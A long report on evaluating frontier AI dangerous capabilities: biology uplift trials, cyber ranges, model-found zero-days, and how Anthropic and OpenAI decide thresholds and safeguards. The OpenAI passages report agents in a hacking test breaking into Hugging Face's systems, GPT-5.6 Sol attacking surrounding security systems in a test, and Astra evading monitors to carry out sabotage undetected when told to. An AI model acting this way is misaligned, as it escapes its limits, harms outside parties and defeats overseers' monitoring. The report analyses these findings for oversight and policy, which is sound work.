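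Another explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, the only one on which the model group had done worse. Part of the task was planning that participants could do on a computer before touching any equipment. The original study had counted 56 people in the model group as getting a key planning choice right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, so lack of manual skill was far from the only obstacle.

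That percentage may overstate the novices' ability, since those who planned correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly worded questions much better. They expect a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

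Participants may also not have got the most out of the models. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the tools. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone did not seem to help.

All of these explanations are probably partly true, but they have different implications for safeguards. If manual skill is the obstacle, the result should hold for some time. If the models were weak, the result may already be out of date. If users were unskilled or the sample was too small, the trial may have understated the danger even in 2025.

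### The grey zone

A developer may be unable to make a strong case either that the risk is low or that it is high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone", and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". Hacking ability is easier to determine, because testers can check whether a model broke into a system. For biological weapons, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk nine months after it applied its Level 3 safeguards, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

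Slow trials make this worse. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. According to METR, companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A finding of no uplift loses much of its value when a better model arrives, while a finding of substantial uplift would stay useful longer because newer models would presumably help novices at least as much.

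Developers have mostly worded their recent statements cautiously. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. In August 2026 OpenAI still said it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High.

Anthropic has come closer to saying that its results are no longer ambiguous. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, it judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. But in the card's body, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes that threshold, and that the test results suggest it "may". The tests it lists do not include a laboratory trial with novices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page published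 in November, describes the company's newest model as capable enough in biology that people could misuse it to build dangerous bioweapons. This public warning is firmer than before, but a sceptic would still want to know which experiment supports it.

It is also becoming less clear whether models cross the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

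Applying safeguards can weaken a company's incentive to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing that question once it has the necessary protections in place. This is sensible for a company deciding how to release its own product, since the answer would not change what it does, but it leaves outsiders with less information.

### Evidence that could settle the question

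The most direct way to show that the risk is high would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and better-trained users, and find a large effect. METR suggests that a rise of, say, 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret now that researchers know how novices do without AI. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 21.6 per cent would take about 80 people per group, roughly the size of the first trial. It would help if researchers and sceptics agreed beforehand on what size of effect would count, since people can dismiss a number much more easily once they have seen it.

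Even if a trial clearly showed that models help with each step, a sceptic could still doubt that a novice could obtain everything needed and complete the whole process. The first trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of a single project. Testing whether novices could obtain what they need and complete the process would require a trial closer to Righetti's original proposal, in which participants had to buy their own equipment.

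For trials like this one, METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funds. The trial occupied four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, within the range of what some question sets cost to build, and most of that expense is the same however many models researchers test. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with contributions from several companies or under government test institutes. Trials of whether models help expert teams design new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

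Showing that the risk is low would take a much larger trial. Researchers would need a strong model, users who knew how to get the most from it, and enough participants to show that the model probably doesn't double the success rate. They would have to repeat the trial as models improved. Detecting a moderate effect, such as the rise from 5 to 10 per cent, would also take more than 860 people in all, over five times as many as took part in 2025.

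## Testing for hacking ability, where results can be checked

Testers can check whether a model can break into computers by having it attack a copy of real software or a simulated company network, cut off from the internet so that a successful attack harms nobody. The model does much the same work as it would in a real attack, and testers can usually see whether it succeeded. Biology testers, by contrast, have to infer the danger from quizzes, written plans and harmless viruses.

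Most attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Testers give a model a program's source code and ask it to find one. They prefer flaws that nobody knew about, called zero-days, because known flaws may appear in the model's training data. A flaw does no damage by itself, so testers also ask the model to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. The most elaborate tests use a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must cross machine by machine to reach a target.

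Exploits are the easiest of these results to verify, because anyone with the same software can run the code and see whether it works. A reported flaw is harder to verify, because someone has to judge whether it is real and how serious it is. Results from a cyber range are clear for the simulated network, but real companies may be better defended.

### What Anthropic published in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, presented technical evidence that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser.

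Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed the rest. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. Another was 16 years old and affected FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, though the researchers did not consider it critical. The model also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, a related operating system, that gave someone with no login full control of a server. It found a flaw in the software that separates cloud customers from one another, but failed to turn it into a working exploit.

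The most informative comparison used flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. The target was a test version of one part of the browser without its outer defences, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over somebody's computer. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while neither of the two earlier models took full control of any.

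Carlini and colleagues also mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Biology researchers have struggled to demonstrate this kind of uplift. However, the example is an anecdote without a comparison group, and software engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

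### Confirmed flaws and estimated ones

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, a figure extrapolated from 198 of its reports that human experts had reviewed. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of those reports and came within one level in 98 per cent. If the other reports were equally good, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more in the "high" category just below. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws.

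In May, Anthropic gave fuller figures for open-source software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported how many of the findings had reached the software's maintainers by 22 May.

| Open-source findings, May 2026 | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported by the model | 23,019 | Model's own count |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | Model's estimate |
| Of those, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
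| Assessed flaws that were real | 1,587 | Confirmed |
| Assessed flaws that were high or critical | 1,094 | Confirmed |
| High or critical flaws expected in total | Nearly 3,900 | Projection |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | Count |
| Flaws patched | 97 | Confirmed |

The projection is the 6,202 flaws multiplied by 62.4 per cent, the share that assessors had confirmed as high or critical. This assumes that the flaws still waiting for assessment resemble those already assessed, so the projection is too high if the assessors started with the most convincing reports.

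The May figures are also less favorable than those for the 198 reports from April. More than a third of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical were either less serious than rated or not real. Still, nine in ten were real, and finding over a thousand confirmed serious flaws in a few weeks is remarkable.

Few of the flaws had been fixed, which made some readers suspicious. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Schneier on Security, complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. A simpler explanation is that people can fix flaws only so fast. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that fixing flaws is harder than finding them and that this is a major challenge for cybersecurity. Outsiders could at least inspect the 97 fixes and 88 published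 security advisories.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the rest, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers exploit it. Carlini and colleagues did publish digital fingerprints of some of the secret documents, though they concede that a fingerprint proves nothing about a document's contents until the document is released. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then confirm that the company already had it in April. So outsiders can check claims about hacking, but for the most serious flaws they may have to wait months, and a company may be asking them to act in the meantime.

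### Whether cheaper models could do the same

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and reaches a different conclusion about each.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found two likely reasons why some people had reported that the two models were equally good. They may have seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the tests, so those tests could not show much difference between them.

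Epoch AI could not measure progress in finding flaws the same way because no public test was still hard enough, so it looked at official records of high- and critical-severity flaws in software from 21 organisations. The number of flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and a search on that scale would have found many more flaws even with an older model.

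Sceptics mainly object that cheaper models could have found the same flaws. The post on Schneier on Security calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one real, low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they had used before.

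If the objection is right, Mythos Preview would pose little marginal risk, the term safety frameworks use for the risk a model adds to what other tools already make possible. Restricting it would then do little to stop attackers from finding flaws, and Anthropic would have a weaker case for asking rivals to restrict similar models.

Part of the objection is consistent with what Anthropic had written. Carlini and colleagues said that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they advised defenders to start with such models immediately. The curl result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because other AI tools had already searched that code and its maintainers had fixed the flaws those tools found, leaving little for a better model to discover.

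AISLE's result doesn't show how well small models search for flaws. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is much easier than finding it in a large program. A model that flags nearly everything as suspicious will also flag most real flaws, but someone then has to read all its false alarms. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. It can often write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, which saves human experts a lot of time and would help attackers as much as defenders.

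The reply is strongest on exploitation, where the objection barely applies. Someone with a cheap model and a list of flaws still has to turn a flaw into an attack, and the older models tested could rarely do so. Even so, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of being too alarmist, put the chance at "50/50". Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about finding flaws by giving several models the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, then having experts assess the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

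### Crossing a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos Preview attack whole networks. The easier test network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which test single skills and which no model could solve before April 2025.

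The institute had given Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. No defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a test range built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

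The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had beaten both ranges. GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. This made the danger easier to believe, because it no longer depended on one company's product. It also meant that restricting Mythos Preview alone could not contain such abilities.

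| Published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
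| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute also tracks the length of hacking task that a model can finish 80 per cent of the time, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, but the institute could not say by how much because it was running out of hard tests. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

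Zero Energy, a simulated research company, was supposed to last longer than the earlier ranges. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had left a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges. It did not deliberately plant one in Zero Energy, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team.

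OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy, a cyber test, the first time the AI Security Institute used it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded without human help in every completed run. A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest single run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

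Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that made the models' task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but the institute compared their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. It plans to test breaking in from outside separately in the next version.

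Switching off the safeguards was appropriate for measuring ability, since a thief with the model's weights could do the same. But the result therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The lack of defenders matters more for judging the danger, because a human team might notice an intruder during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

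### What success in every run proves

A model that succeeds in all of its runs may still fail sometimes. Suppose its true chance of success on each run is *p*. Then its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. To find the lowest value of *p* that remains reasonably plausible, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound. For ten successes in ten runs it is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 per cent. It is 76 per cent for GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs and 78 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve. To show a success rate of at least 95 per cent, the institute would need 59 successes in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, those runs would cost about $10,000, a tiny fraction of what the laboratory trial with novices cost.

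Small numbers of runs are less informative when results are mixed. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the older version in three. If the two were equally able, chance would produce a gap that large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. By contrast, chance cannot plausibly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra always beat Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

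The 78 per cent figure applies only to Zero Energy. All twelve runs took place on the same network, so any unusual weakness in it, including the setup error, could have helped the model every time. To estimate how many companies GPT-6.2 Astra could break into, the institute would need to test it on many different networks, and each one takes months to build.

Tests on more varied targets show lower success rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, covers attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

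A failure in these tests is much less conclusive than a success, whereas the reverse is true of biology quizzes. GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time or different instructions, and Thesis9 notes that the institute describes even the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Beating Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model can attack a hardened network from within, but it provides less evidence about how much damage the model would do in a company whose staff are fighting back.

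### No hacking threshold at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic had much firmer evidence about hacking than about biological weapons, but its Responsible Scaling Policy contained no formal threshold for hacking. The company held back Mythos Preview because it judged the model too dangerous to release widely, although the policy did not require it to. The July 2026 version still has no hacking threshold.

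Anthropic therefore had no rule, written before the model existed, to show anyone who doubted its motives. The post on Schneier on Security described Project Glasswing as "a fantastic PR move", and Anthropic could not reply that it had to act because the model had reached a result named in advance. It could only offer its evidence, which was good enough for Epoch AI and the UK institute to examine without a threshold. They largely supported Anthropic's claims about exploitation.

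A written threshold helped outsiders judge the Astra models. The UK institute could compare what it had seen in Zero Energy with OpenAI's definition of the Critical level, particularly the part about devising new attacks from a high-level goal. It said the results supported OpenAI's rating.

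## Deciding that a threshold is crossed and applying safeguards

A developer's own leaders decide whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. They use test results as evidence, but they don't have to base their decision on any particular score.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the committee can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper tests such as laboratory studies. The committee considers all the evidence, so it can discount a score if it thinks the test was poor. It also judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

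The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the committee. The company's leadership also appoints the committee's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed also depends on the people who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

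Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its policy, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. A third party also reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The reviewer might find that Anthropic skipped a step, but does not decide whether a model is dangerous.

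### Two burdens of proof

A developer can add safeguards once it has evidence that a model is dangerous, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model is safe. Waiting for evidence of danger may lead it to release a dangerous model while tests are still going on, but with the other approach, its filters may block legitimate work by users of a harmless model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before they had evidence of danger. Anthropic did so for biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI did so later that year when it gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in biology. OpenAI had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

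### Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards it calls ASL-3, which were meant to prevent both misuse and theft. The company uses classifiers to prevent misuse. These are AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 also described slower checks, in which a stronger model would re-examine suspicious conversations, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The plans also included vetting customers who needed an exemption, such as safety testers.

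Anthropic focused on a few measures to prevent theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits and would be easier to catch.

Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that it could apply the Level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers fitted the classifiers into the company's products and kept them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Because the policy made this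 a public goal, people with other priorities had a reason to help. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

He is less satisfied with the work on security. Some staff thought the aim was to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover these employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without limiting data transfers. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

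On 14 May 2025, Anthropic settled on the lower standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. However, it narrowed the standard in the same month that it declared it met, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether it had adjusted the requirement to fit what it had built.

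It is also unclear how much the filters would hinder a determined attacker. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimates that people can jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours' work, which would hardly delay someone spending months on a weapon. The commenter says they have thought about this for only about five hours and may be wrong.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky found that this had a useful side effect, because when staff propose to relax a filter or grant an exemption, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

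### Why precaution persuades few outsiders

A company can easily justify a precautionary decision internally, because it only has to show that it cannot rule out the danger. But this leaves it with little evidence to offer a rival or a government that wants to know whether the danger is real. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026, writing that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

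A simple calculation shows why the same evidence can justify action by one company and not by another. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $1 billion of harm if a model is dangerous and would achieve nothing if it is harmless. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguard is worth having when

*p* × $1 billion > cost of the safeguard

If filters cost the developer $20 million, it should add them whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. Now suppose a rival can prevent the same harm only by delaying a product, at a cost of $400 million. It should do so only if *p* is above 40 per cent. The two companies could care equally about the public and agree that *p* is 10 per cent, and the developer would still be right to act and the rival right to refuse. (The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the rival's costs are much higher.)

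When the developer adds its filters, the rival learns only that the developer thinks *p* is above 2 per cent. If the developer gave up $400 million by delaying its model, it would show that it thought the danger much more likely. The Level 3 safeguards were affordable, which made them easy to adopt, but for the same reason outsiders learned little from their adoption.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

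OpenAI also based its initial assessment of Astra's hacking ability on what it could not rule out, but within a month it had evidence that the danger was real.

OpenAI's framework describes the safeguards for a High model in some detail. For a Critical model, it contains only the promise to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

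In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its security after the incident when the first worrying results for Astra came in.

| 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | None yet | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
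| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Astra may be Critical | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
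| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model |

Some of the evidence for the rating came from tests on V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public too recently for the model to have learned about them in training. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

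OpenAI took 25 days to move from saying it "cannot rule out" that a threshold had been crossed to saying that a model "meets" it, whereas Anthropic was still unsure whether the biological weapons threshold had been crossed nine months after it had acted.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra require more resources than filters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

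OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

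OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being detected. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), outside testers including the UK AI Security Institute examined the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

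Whether OpenAI did what its framework required is debatable. It did not halt all development of Astra, and smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. But the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI believed it had done so by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical. However, it specified them in a few weeks, after the model existed. On 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, it announced that it would revise the framework. Outsiders therefore had no standard written in advance to compare the new safeguards with.

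The threshold only partly explains the pauses. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, and it might have tightened its security even without a framework. The threshold most clearly affected the work that OpenAI paused on 7 August, when it had seen only preliminary results.

OpenAI has since moved its checks to earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. At the time, OpenAI was still writing a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards for research and internal use as well as release.

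### The pressure against declaring a crossing

The more a company has to give up when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, the more it gains by finding that the model has not. Karnofsky describes this problem as an insider in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the levels after Level 3 covered models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or dramatically speed up AI research. People at the company generally understood that at those levels it would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. In February 2026 its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

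Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders cannot easily check that, but his admission of the pressure is more believable because it embarrasses Anthropic.

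Such pressure can affect an assessment even if nobody lies. Testers make many small choices about how hard to push a model, and a weak test makes it easier to conclude that the model is safe. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models' abilities much, but omissions like this could unintentionally make a model look safer than it is.

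OpenAI faced less of this pressure when it rated Astra as Critical, because it already had safeguards that it considered adequate and could release the model two days later. A company is more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if it can meet the requirements that follow. But it could also withhold the declaration until its safeguards were ready, which might leave the public uninformed for months. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by announcing in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level.

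### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It explained that ambiguous test results had weakened the public case that the risk was real, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet the policy's higher requirements. It could have solved the last problem by defining the next levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

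Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund compare the new policy with the old one:

| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards already in place | Level 3 | Anthropic will keep at least Level 3 for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at a later level | A recommendation for the industry |
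| If safeguards fall short | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Anthropic could lower its planned safeguards if rivals did not match them | Anthropic will add stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Future work | Loosely defined higher levels | A public list of specific but non-binding goals |

The removal of the implied pause drew the most criticism. Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaces that language with regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. If its reasoning depends partly on a model's marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must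 both approve the report.

Karnofsky expects this to make Anthropic's assessments more honest. Staff no longer have to argue either that a model is below a threshold or that the safeguards meet a fixed standard, so they can describe the risk as they see it. That seems right, but if reporting a high risk has no fixed consequence for Anthropic, the report will also do less to restrain the company.

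By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that the company remains free to pause when it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

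The freedom to pause in version 3.1 is much weaker than the old promise, because any company may stop training a model whenever it likes.

### The dispute over the dropped pause

Critics of version 3 accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said in more than a dozen conversations that the policy bound the company. When the commenter objected to other things Anthropic had done, employees would answer that those cases involved vague assurances, whereas the policy was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. The commenter also told employees that no company could protect its weights from state hackers in time, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. The employees dismissed this prediction, which turned out to be right.

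Anthropic's written policy had always allowed for revision, including in response to rivals' actions. That is a fair answer to people who relied only on the text, but a weaker one to those who had employees' assurances that the commitment was firm. The commenter does not blame Karnofsky personally and describes his statements over the years as clear and consistent.

A separate complaint is that Anthropic gave up a way to show it was serious. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. But they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and giving up the threat of a pause matters less if few people believed it.

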